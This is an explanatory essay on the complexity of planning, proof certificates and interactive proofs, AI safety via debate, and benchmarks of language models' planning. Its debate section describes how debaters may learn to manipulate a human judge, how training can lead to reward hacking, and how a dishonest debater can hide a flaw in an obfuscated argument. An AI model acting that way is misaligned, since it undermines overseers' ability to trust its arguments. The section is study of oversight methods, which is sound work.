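Nobody knows whether the Pythagorean triples problem has a proof much shorter than 200 terabytes, but we do know the exact length of the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. A move takes the top disc from one peg and puts it on another, but never on a smaller disc. The goal is to rebuild the tower on the third peg.

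Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be together on one other peg. After its last move, they must all move again, onto it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, the next values are 3, 7 and 15, and in general T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. At one move per second, twenty discs take about twelve days (1,048,575 moves), and sixty-four take about 585 billion years.

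In the three-peg Tower of Hanoi, the description of the task grows slowly as discs are added. For 20 discs, it needs only 60 facts of the form "disc 5 is on peg 2" and 120 actions, one for each disc and each choice of where it moves from and to. The shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves, and its length roughly doubles with each added disc, so it is too long to serve as a certificate.

The claim that the tower can be moved still has a short proof, which is the argument that gave us the formula. The plan also has a short description. If we number the discs from the smallest up, the disc that moves at step k is one more than the number of times 2 divides k, so step 12 moves disc 3. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planning in general, that exponentially long plans do not by themselves put a problem outside NP, because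 another kind of certificate might exist. To find out whether one does, we need to know how hard planning is.

### Planning and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, because a program can try every certificate in turn and reuse the same memory each time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than both, but nobody has even proved that it differs from P.

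Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. STRIPS is a standard way of writing planning tasks, in which a state is a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it.

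A task with m facts has at most 2ᵐ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ᵐ actions. To decide whether some plan leads from state S to state T in at most N actions, a program can try every state M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether S leads to M, and M to T, in at most N/2 actions each. It checks each half the same way, until N is 1 and it only has to look for a single action. After checking the first half, it can erase its work and reuse the memory for the second.

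For a task with 60 facts, at most about 60 of these questions are open at once, and the program has to remember only a few states for each, so about 10,000 bits of memory are enough. The running time can be very long, because the program may try 2⁶⁰ halfway points at each of 60 levels, but PSPACE sets no limit on time.

For the other half of the proof, Bylander showed how to write any computation by a machine with polynomial memory as a planning task. The facts describe what is on each square of the machine's memory tape, where the machine is reading and its internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes one action for each square of the tape. A plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine answers yes, and the plan's actions are the steps of the computation. Such a machine can run for exponentially many steps, so the plan can be exponentially long.

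Simple actions don't make the problem much easier. It remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. According to Edelkamp and colleagues, later work showed that this also holds for two preconditions and one postcondition. With one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP.

Edelkamp and colleagues used a SAT solver to search for the tasks of this simplest kind that need the longest plans. With five facts, a task can need up to 29 actions. With six facts, which give 64 states, it can need up to 39, and proving this limit took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven, they found a task that needs 50 actions but could not show that no task needs more. The slow growth suggests that plans in this restricted case may always be short, which would put the problem in NP, but three small cases can't establish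 this.

### Why short certificates would imply NP = PSPACE

Suppose a sound and complete certificate system for solvable planning tasks had short certificates, which need not be plans, and a polynomial-time verifier. Planning would then be in NP. Any other problem in PSPACE can be translated into planning in polynomial time, so it would be in NP too. For example, to prove that the first player wins a board game that always ends within a polynomial number of moves, we could translate the position into a planning task and use that task's certificate. Since NP is contained in PSPACE, the two classes would be equal.

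Short certificates for every unsolvable task would have the same consequence. They would put planning, and with it all of PSPACE, into coNP. Swapping the yes and no answers of a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, because a machine with limited memory can finish its computation and then reverse its answer. It can always finish because, if it runs for more steps than it has possible memory contents, it is repeating itself and can stop. The swapped problem would therefore be in coNP, so the original would be in NP.

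Planning differs from satisfiability, where yes answers always have short certificates and it is unknown whether no answers always do. In planning, if short certificates always exist for one answer, they always exist for the other. If NP and PSPACE are different, as most researchers believe, every sound verifier leaves some solvable tasks and some unsolvable ones without a short certificate it can check quickly. Every unreachable goal has an inductive set that proves it unreachable, but under the same assumption, for some goals no such set has a short description that a verifier can check quickly.

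The argument does not identify which tasks lack short certificates. Needing a long plan does not prove that a task lacks one, since the Tower of Hanoi needs a long plan but has a short certificate. A short program could name the state after any given number of steps, but the verifier would still have to confirm that every step obeys the rules. One bad step is a certificate that the program is wrong, but the kind of claim that a billion billion steps contain no bad one has no known short certificate.

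### Restrictions that make certificates short again

If we ask only for plans of at most n² actions, where n is the length of the task's description, the plan is again a short certificate and the problem is in NP. The limit has to be polynomial in n. Bylander also considered a version in which the task specifies the limit as a number k, and this version is still PSPACE-complete. A 31-digit number can exceed 2¹⁰⁰, so even a short description can set a limit too large to have any effect.

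A polynomial limit on plan length gives short certificates only for yes answers. "No plan has at most 100 actions" is still a claim about every sequence of up to 100 actions, and if every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

Another restriction is that no action makes a fact false. Every action in a shortest plan then makes at least one new fact true, so the plan has no more actions than there are facts. This again puts the problem in NP. It can still be hard, because an action may require some fact to be false, and the planner has to avoid making that fact true too early.

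Bylander also found restrictions under which a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists, so that both answers are easy to check. Under one of them, every action has a single postcondition and can require facts to be true but not false. The algorithm then only needs to look for a plan that first makes facts true and then makes facts false. A slightly modified version of the block-stacking problem has this form, and the halfway point of the plan is the state in which every block is on the table.

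Finding the shortest plan can be much harder than finding a plan of any length. In block-stacking, some plan is always easy to find, but Bylander cites two proofs that finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

### The Swedish tour

Proving that a solution is the best possible means proving both that it works and that nothing better exists. The second proof can take much more work than the first, as Helsgaun's travelling salesman tour of Sweden shows. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* dates the 855,597-unit tour to 18 March 2003 and the matching lower bound, which proves that no tour is shorter, to 20 May 2004.

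According to the University of Waterloo, all 84.8 years of computing on a 2.8 GHz processor went into the lower bound. Finding good tours took far less computing. In August 2001, researchers needed only five and a half days on a much slower processor to find a tour 86 units, or 0.01%, longer than the best one.

To prove a lower bound, the researchers gave each possible link between two places a number that is 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if it does not. In a tour, the numbers on the links at each place add up to 2. If we keep this rule but also allow fractions between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program whose minimum can be found efficiently. Every real tour is still permitted, so this minimum cannot be greater than the length of the shortest tour.

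The linear program's minimum usually comes from a fractional solution, which isn't a tour. The solver then adds a cutting plane, an inequality that every tour satisfies but this fractional solution does not, and solves the linear program again. When new inequalities no longer raise the minimum much, the solver divides the problem into cases and finds a lower bound for each. The smallest of these is a lower bound for the whole problem.

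The table shows how the bound progressed. The researchers ran the case division five times, each time starting with cutting planes from earlier runs.

| Stage | Lower bound | Gap to the tour | Cases examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes only | 855,391 | 0.0241% | – |
| Run 1 | 855,493 | 0.0122% | 2,011 |
| Run 2 | 855,528 | 0.0081% | 2,965 |
| Run 3 | 855,579 | 0.0021% | 10,355 |
| Run 4 | 855,583 | 0.0016% | 14,367 |
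| Run 5 | 855,597 | 0 | 167,263 |

The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* gives the tour's length as about 72,500 kilometres, so a unit is about 85 metres. The last run examined more than five times as many cases as the other four combined, and it closed a gap of 14 units, or 1.2 kilometres. It ended in January 2004, and the researchers then spent until May checking the 14,827,429 cutting planes they had used, because a single invalid one could have excluded a shorter tour.

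The first bound was enough for someone driving the route, because it proved that no other tour could be more than about 17 kilometres shorter.

### Certificates for optimal plans

Planning programs that promise the cheapest plan make the same double claim, and in most cases nobody can check the second part. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, propose a certificate for it. They adopt five requirements that Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson set out in 2023:

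- Soundness: if the verifier accepts the certificate, the plan is optimal.
- Completeness: every optimal plan has a certificate of its optimality.
- Efficient generation: an existing planner can be changed to produce certificates with at most polynomial extra work.
- Efficient verification: the verifier runs in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.
- Generality: many different kinds of planners can produce the certificates efficiently.

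The certificate extends the inductive set by attaching a cost to each state. To prove that no plan costs less than B, it describes a set of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost so far. The set must contain the start with cost 0. If it contains (s, c) and the rules allow an action in s, it must also contain the resulting state paired with the higher cost, as long as that cost is below B. It may not contain a goal state with a cost below B.

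For example, in the three-block task from earlier, C starts on A, A and B start on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Is the three-move plan the shortest? A block is misplaced if it is not directly on the block or table that supports it in the finished tower. All three blocks are misplaced at the start, since A has to be on B, B on C, and C on the table.

To prove that no plan is shorter than three moves, we can use the set of all pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is a cost, in which c plus the number of misplaced blocks in s is at least 3. The start belongs to this set because its cost is 0 and three blocks are misplaced. Each action raises the cost by 1 and moves only one block, so the sum never falls, and every pair reachable from the start is also in the set. A goal state has no misplaced blocks, so reaching one costs at least 3.

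Dold and colleagues write the set and the proofs of its three conditions as linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. The proofs use the rules of cutting planes, a proof system that has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, and a rule for introducing new variables as abbreviations. An existing program, VeriPB, can check the result.

A planner can record a proof that no cheaper plan exists while it runs A*, the standard search algorithm for cheapest plans. For each state it encounters, A* adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high. It always continues from the state with the lowest total. When it takes a goal state of cost B from its list, every other state still on the list has a total of at least B. The certificate combines the states A* already explored with a small proof from the estimating method for each state still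 on the list. The planner doesn't know B until the end, so it writes placeholders and fills them in afterwards.

Recording takes only a constant factor more time than the search, provided the estimating method can also record its reasoning with only constant-factor overhead. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for two methods, including pattern databases, which store exact costs for a simplified task that ignores some of the facts. The 2023 certificate system had difficulty with pattern databases. Dold and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the fifth requirement, generality, is met.

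Certificates can still be long. If A* has to explore a billion states, the certificate has to account for all of them, and a verifier that runs in time polynomial in the certificate's size still has to read the whole certificate.

### The sum-check protocol

A certificate is fixed before the verifier reads it. A verifier can do much more if it can ask randomly chosen questions. In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages before the verifier accepts or rejects. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier runs in polynomial time and tosses coins that the prover cannot predict. Soundness becomes slightly weaker, because a false claim may now pass with tiny probability.

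The main technique is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values without computing most of them. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = 3x²y + 2x + y + 1.

The prover claims to know the sum of g over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the correct sum is 13. We could add four values ourselves, but 100 variables would give 2¹⁰⁰ values.

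All arithmetic is modulo 101, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d roots, just as with ordinary numbers. Two different polynomials of degree d therefore agree on at most d of the 101 possible inputs.

In the first round, the prover leaves x open and sums over y only. The result is a polynomial in one variable:

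g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X² + 4X + 3.

The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to the claimed 13. A wrong polynomial could also pass this check, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 20. The prover must then justify the polynomial's value there, which is 1,283, or 71 modulo 101.

In the second round, the prover must show that g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) is 71 modulo 101. It keeps y as a variable and sends g(20, Y), which reduces to 90Y + 41. The values at 0 and 1 are 41 and 131, and their sum of 172 leaves remainder 71, as required. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and computes that 90 × 7 + 41 leaves remainder 65. No variables remain, so the verifier evaluates g(20, 7) itself and gets 8,448. This also leaves remainder 65, so the verifier accepts.

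Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 14. It can't send the correct first polynomial, because the values 3 and 10 don't add up to 14. It has to send a different one, and the table shows one such attempt with the same two challenges.

| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 13 | 14 |
| First message | 3X² + 4X + 3 | 2X² + 6X + 3 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 11 = 14 |
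| Value at the challenge 20 | 71 | 14 |
| Second message | 90Y + 41 | 33Y + 41 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 41 + 131, leaving 71 | 41 + 74, leaving 14 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 65 | 70 |
| Verifier's own value of g(20, 7) | 65: accept | 65: reject |

The false polynomial agrees with the correct one at 0 and at 2. If the verifier had chosen either number, the prover could have answered truthfully from then on and escaped detection. A false polynomial of degree 2 can agree with the correct one at no more than two points, so the chance of escaping in the first round is at most 2/101. In the second round the polynomials are straight lines, which meet at one point at most, so the chance is at most 1/101. A cheating prover therefore escapes detection over both rounds with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, this bound falls to about 10⁻¹⁸.

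The verifier must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, because a false polynomial of high enough degree could match the correct one at every possible challenge. It must also keep each challenge secret until the prover has sent the polynomial which that challenge will test. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 20 could send a false polynomial that matches the correct one at 20. A record of the conversation therefore does not convince a third person, who cannot tell whether the prover knew the challenges in advance.

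For a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each, the protocol takes n rounds, and a cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most nd/p, where p is the prime modulus. The verifier has to evaluate the polynomial only once.

We can use the protocol to prove that a logical formula is unsatisfiable. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not a" with 1 − a, and replace "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying the results for all the clauses gives a polynomial that is 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other one. Its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions, so the prover has to show that this sum is 0. The prime has to be larger than 2ⁿ, because otherwise a positive number of solutions could be divisible by it.

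For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the degree in each variable is at most 400. The verifier would accept a false claim with probability at most 40,000/2¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The conversation takes 100 rounds, whether or not the formula has a short written proof of unsatisfiability.

### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every yes answer through a conversation, while false claims almost always fail. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. Showing that PSPACE contains IP is fairly simple, because a program with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation and work out the prover's best answers. To show that IP contains PSPACE, Shamir used formulas in which "for every" and "there is" alternate many times. He turned these formulas into polynomials, replacing "there is" with a kind of addition and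 "for every" with multiplication. The multiplications would raise the polynomial's degree exponentially, so the protocol has to keep the degree low at each step.

Since planning is in PSPACE, a prover can convince a verifier that a goal is reachable even if the shortest plan has 2¹⁰⁰ actions, or that a goal is unreachable even if there is no short inductive set to prove it. Neither the prover nor the verifier has to write down the plan or the set.

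The hard computation falls to the prover. In the first round of sum-check on a polynomial with 100 variables, an honest prover has to add up the polynomial's values over all 2⁹⁹ settings of the other variables for each of a few values of the first. Knowing the answer, or even a good reason for it, is not enough. For planning problems, Shamir's theorem assumes a prover that can solve any problem in PSPACE. Soundness doesn't depend on the prover having this power, so a weak prover is no more able to deceive the verifier, but it may be unable to convince the verifier of a true claim.

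### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the single prover with two AI systems that argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's analogy with complexity theory, a polynomial-time judge who reads one system's answer can settle questions in NP, while a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. The judge doesn't need random challenges, because the opponent chooses what to question.

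Bylander's method of halving a plan can be turned into such a debate. Suppose Alice claims that a planner can move the 20-disc tower in at most 2²⁰ moves, and Bob denies it. Alice names the state halfway through. Bob chooses the half he doubts, Alice names the state halfway through that, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single move, and the judge checks whether one move leads from the first position to the second.

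If Alice is right, she can always name a correct halfway state, and every choice by Bob leads to a legal move. If she is wrong, at least one of the two halves is impossible whichever halfway state she names. Bob keeps picking an impossible half until Alice has to defend an illegal move. The same game works whether she is right or wrong, and the judge checks only one move out of a million.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits a judge has to read in a debate. In what they call cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify Bob's gate, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. They proved that if debate can settle a question, the judge needs to read only a number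 of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

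*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three later experiments that used language models as debaters, with human and AI judges. The judges were more accurate when two models argued than when they questioned a single model. This supports the idea that an opponent helps, though the single model had been told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

In theory, the judge applies a fixed rule without error, but real judges do not. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that must learn what the judge accepts from one verdict at a time. They construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least a constant times d × k mistakes, whereas in ordinary online learning k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller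 term. They also point out that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists.

Training may also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that the judge's performance stayed stable during debate training, but predicts that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless additional rules restrict them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength. The success rate still fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

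### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the game about the tower only if he can tell which half of the plan is impossible. He always can with unlimited computing power, but with limited power he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her mistake is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither side can find the mistake in it.

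For example, suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. She splits the range from 2 to its square root in half and argues that neither half contains a divisor. Bob can show that she is wrong with a fast primality test, but to know which half contains the divisor, he would have to begin factoring the number. He can only guess, and Alice, who doesn't need to know the divisor either, then splits the half he chose. The debate takes about 1,024 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

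In this example the judge could run the primality test too. For most questions there is no such test, and Bob can only say that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, so the judge can't simply believe him. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that flawed arguments of this kind arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

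Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with limited computing power, but the debaters can no longer go into detail only where they disagree.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the division into smaller claims, but Bob gives each claim a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the factoring example, Bob could give each half of the range a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she cannot show that his estimate is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins.

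The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument. If her conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities of her claims, Bob can defeat it by slightly doubting many of them. Her argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that such small changes make little difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for claims that rest on imprecise human judgements. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of them found and repaired the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

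*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are incorrect or don't support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one.

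If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses if he can show this.

The measure of sensitivity, ρ, comes from a linear program. Each paper gets a weight, chosen so that every group of papers whose failure would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is ρ. For 66 papers, each weight is 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. For 50 papers, each weight is 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks a paper with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a bad one with probability at least 1/ρ.

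When each paper's support rests on further claims, the debate goes down several levels, and Bob's chance after d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 claims at each step, the third level contains 970,299 claims, and if ρ = 4, Bob can expect to find a false one after about 64 attempts. Li and colleagues also proved that the guarantee holds for every individual question, while the 2025 protocol guarantees only that few questions go wrong on average.

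They then proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better than about ρᵈ attempts if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts on individual questions. This limit matters for arguments in which every step has to be right, as in most plans and mathematical proofs. If Alice divides an argument of a million steps in half 20 times, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 2²⁰, or about a million, so a challenger who cannot see where the mistake is saves nothing over checking every step.

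## Can current AI models find plans and recognise impossible goals?

Planning is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for every task is very unlikely to exist. Researchers still have to measure how well a particular AI model handles the tasks people actually give it, because that doesn't follow from the complexity result. In a typical test, they give a language model the rules, the start state and the goal, and ask for a plan. Many researchers write the task in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard format for planning programs.

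The model can reply in five ways:

| Reply | What an outsider can check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A valid plan | Every action is allowed and the last state meets the goal | The goal is reachable |
| An invalid plan | Some action is not allowed, or the last state misses the goal | This plan fails, but another may work |
| "No plan exists", with a certificate | For example, the three conditions for an inductive set | The goal is unreachable |
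| "No plan exists", without a certificate | Nothing | It depends on how often the model is right |
| No answer | Nothing | It depends on how often the model finds plans |

A model's failure to find a plan is some evidence that none exists, and it is stronger evidence when the model is better at finding plans. Suppose half the tasks in a collection are solvable. If a model finds plans for 90% of the solvable ones and fails on a new task from the collection, the chance that this task is unsolvable is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If it finds plans for only 12% of them, the chance is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.44), or about 53%, so its failure is almost no evidence. A certificate of unsolvability is equally convincing from either model.

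### GPT-4 and o1

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT models on block-stacking, parcel deliveries and other small tasks. When a model answered in English, the researchers translated its plan back into the planning language PDDL, and a program called VAL checked it. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid, though it solved about a third of the block-stacking tasks with three to five blocks.

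Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same block-stacking tasks under different names. One version replaced the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, and another replaced them with random strings. Renaming doesn't affect a planning program, because the rules stay the same, but GPT-4 solved hardly any of the renamed tasks. The researchers concluded that it was mostly matching patterns from familiar text.

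A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The table shows how many of 600 block-stacking tasks each model solved without first seeing an example. The two studies used different random strings and prompt wording, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

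| Names used in the task | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 210 | 587 |
| Unrelated words | 1 | 317 |
| Random strings | 0 | 224 |

The improvement did not extend to longer plans. o1-preview solved only 26 of 110 tasks that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 of the smaller tasks in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

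A count of valid plans doesn't show how badly the invalid ones failed. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* that on average only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could be carried out, while the correct plans averaged 8.4 actions. In one of their examples, the first action is impossible because it takes block a off block c when b is on c. But swapping a and b throughout the plan and deleting two unnecessary actions gives the shortest correct plan.

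Repairs of this kind raised the share of valid plans from 21.9% to 27.5%. The repair program chose its changes by comparing each faulty plan with a correct one that a planner had already found, so the increase doesn't mean the models could solve more tasks on their own.

### Frontier models against classical planners

By late 2025, the best language models could solve about as many planning tasks as a strong planning program. For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new instances of each of eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The largest involved stacking 477 blocks or delivering 470 lift passengers. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use other software, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan.

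The classical planner was the first search stage of LAMA, a well-known program, and had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 45 instances each system solved. "Renamed" means random strings replaced all the names. LAMA solves the same number with or without renaming.

| Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
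| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
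| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

With only one attempt per task, the difference between 205 and 204 is too small to show that either system is better. The two systems also solved different tasks. GPT-5 did far better at Childsnack and Spanner and solved three Floortile tasks that LAMA could not, so together they solved at least 257 of the 360. VAL can check a plan from any source, so someone who needs a plan could run both systems.

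Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions. If each action had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model would have to make fewer than about one mistake per 700 actions to complete a 500-action plan half the time. By contrast, in 2024 o1-preview usually failed on tasks that needed 20 to 40 actions.

Renaming still hurt GPT-5, which solved about a quarter fewer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer overall and improved on four of the eight kinds of task, although it wrote much more reasoning. These results make it hard to argue that such models only recall plans for familiar scenarios, at least when they have time to reason.

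In a later revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. With random names, Gemini solved 231, only about 6% fewer than with the original names.

These comparisons do not adjust for differences in hardware. LAMA ran on one processor core, while Corrêa and colleagues estimate that running the openly available model DeepSeek R1 requires over 1,000 GiB of memory. A planner with that much hardware might also solve more tasks.

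### Which tasks still defeat frontier models

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks. More than half of these were in Sokoban and Rovers, where it solved only 15 and 16 of the 45 tasks in each. It solved 79% of the tasks in the other domains.

In Sokoban, a worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can't be moved. If the corner isn't a target and every box is needed, no plan can succeed from that state. A good solver has to recognise before pushing a box that the push would make the goal unreachable, and this may be part of why Sokoban is hard for language models.

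That explanation is less obvious for Rovers, where several vehicles have to visit places, take pictures, gather soil and rock, and transmit the results. Plan length is not a sufficient explanation either, because LAMA's longest plan for the lift had more actions (1,438) than its longest Rovers plan (1,194), and GPT-5 solved 35 of the lift tasks.

Classical planners also remain ahead when the task is to find the shortest or cheapest plan.

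### Recognising impossible goals

Counting valid plans doesn't measure whether a model notices that a goal is impossible. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) took 100 of the small block-stacking tasks and added a condition to each goal that made it unreachable. For example, if the goal is A on B and B on C, we could add that A must also be directly on C. A goal like this can be shown to be impossible in one sentence: every action puts a block in exactly one place, so no block ever rests directly on two others.

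The table shows how o1-preview replied to the 100 unsolvable tasks.

| Names used in the task | Said that no plan exists | Gave an empty plan | Gave a full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27 | 19 | 54 |
| Random strings | 16 | 5 | 79 |

Every full plan the model gave for an unsolvable task was wrong, and a verifier would have rejected it. An empty plan is also wrong unless the starting state already meets the goal. The model recognised 27% of the unsolvable tasks, which was progress because earlier models generally recognised none.

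The bigger problem for someone relying on these replies is that o1-preview also labelled some solvable tasks impossible. When the tasks used ordinary names, it made this mistake on none of the 600 solvable tasks, so all 27 of its "no plan exists" replies were right. When the names were random strings, it made the mistake on 69 of the 600 (11.5%), and only 16 of its 85 "no plan exists" replies (19%) were right. This last percentage would be higher in a collection with a larger share of unsolvable tasks, but a user usually doesn't know that share.

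Later tests cover parts of the planning problem. ACPBench gives models yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about planning tasks, such as whether an action is allowed or whether a fact can ever become true. ACPBench-Hard requires open-ended answers, and Armony and colleagues report that success rates on most of its questions were below 60%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the 1,040 questions of ACPBench-Hard to test whether planning is one ability or several. They tested eleven open models under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and keeping files of states to explore, states visited and dead ends. They then fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a correct answer is

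p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Because the two factors multiply, a strong first ability cannot make up for a weak second one. This formula fit the data better than one with a single ability or one that adds the two abilities.

The first ability mattered most for questions about single steps, such as which actions are allowed now and what state follows. The second mattered most for questions about what can ever be reached and which facts every plan must make true along the way. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but left the second almost unchanged. Keeping files of explored states did not help overall, and did not beat ordinary reasoning in seven of the eight models that could use the files properly.

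Questions about which actions could ever become possible were the hardest for the second ability (difficulty b₂ = 3.63). A model with a second ability of θ₂ = 0 would answer a typical one correctly at most 2.6% of the time, however good it was at single steps.

If this is right, training models to simulate plans better may not teach them to recognise that a goal is unreachable. The evidence is still limited, because predictions of whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly were right 86.1% of the time when based on two abilities, compared with 84.7% when based on one. The largest models tested also had only 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and frontier models may behave differently.

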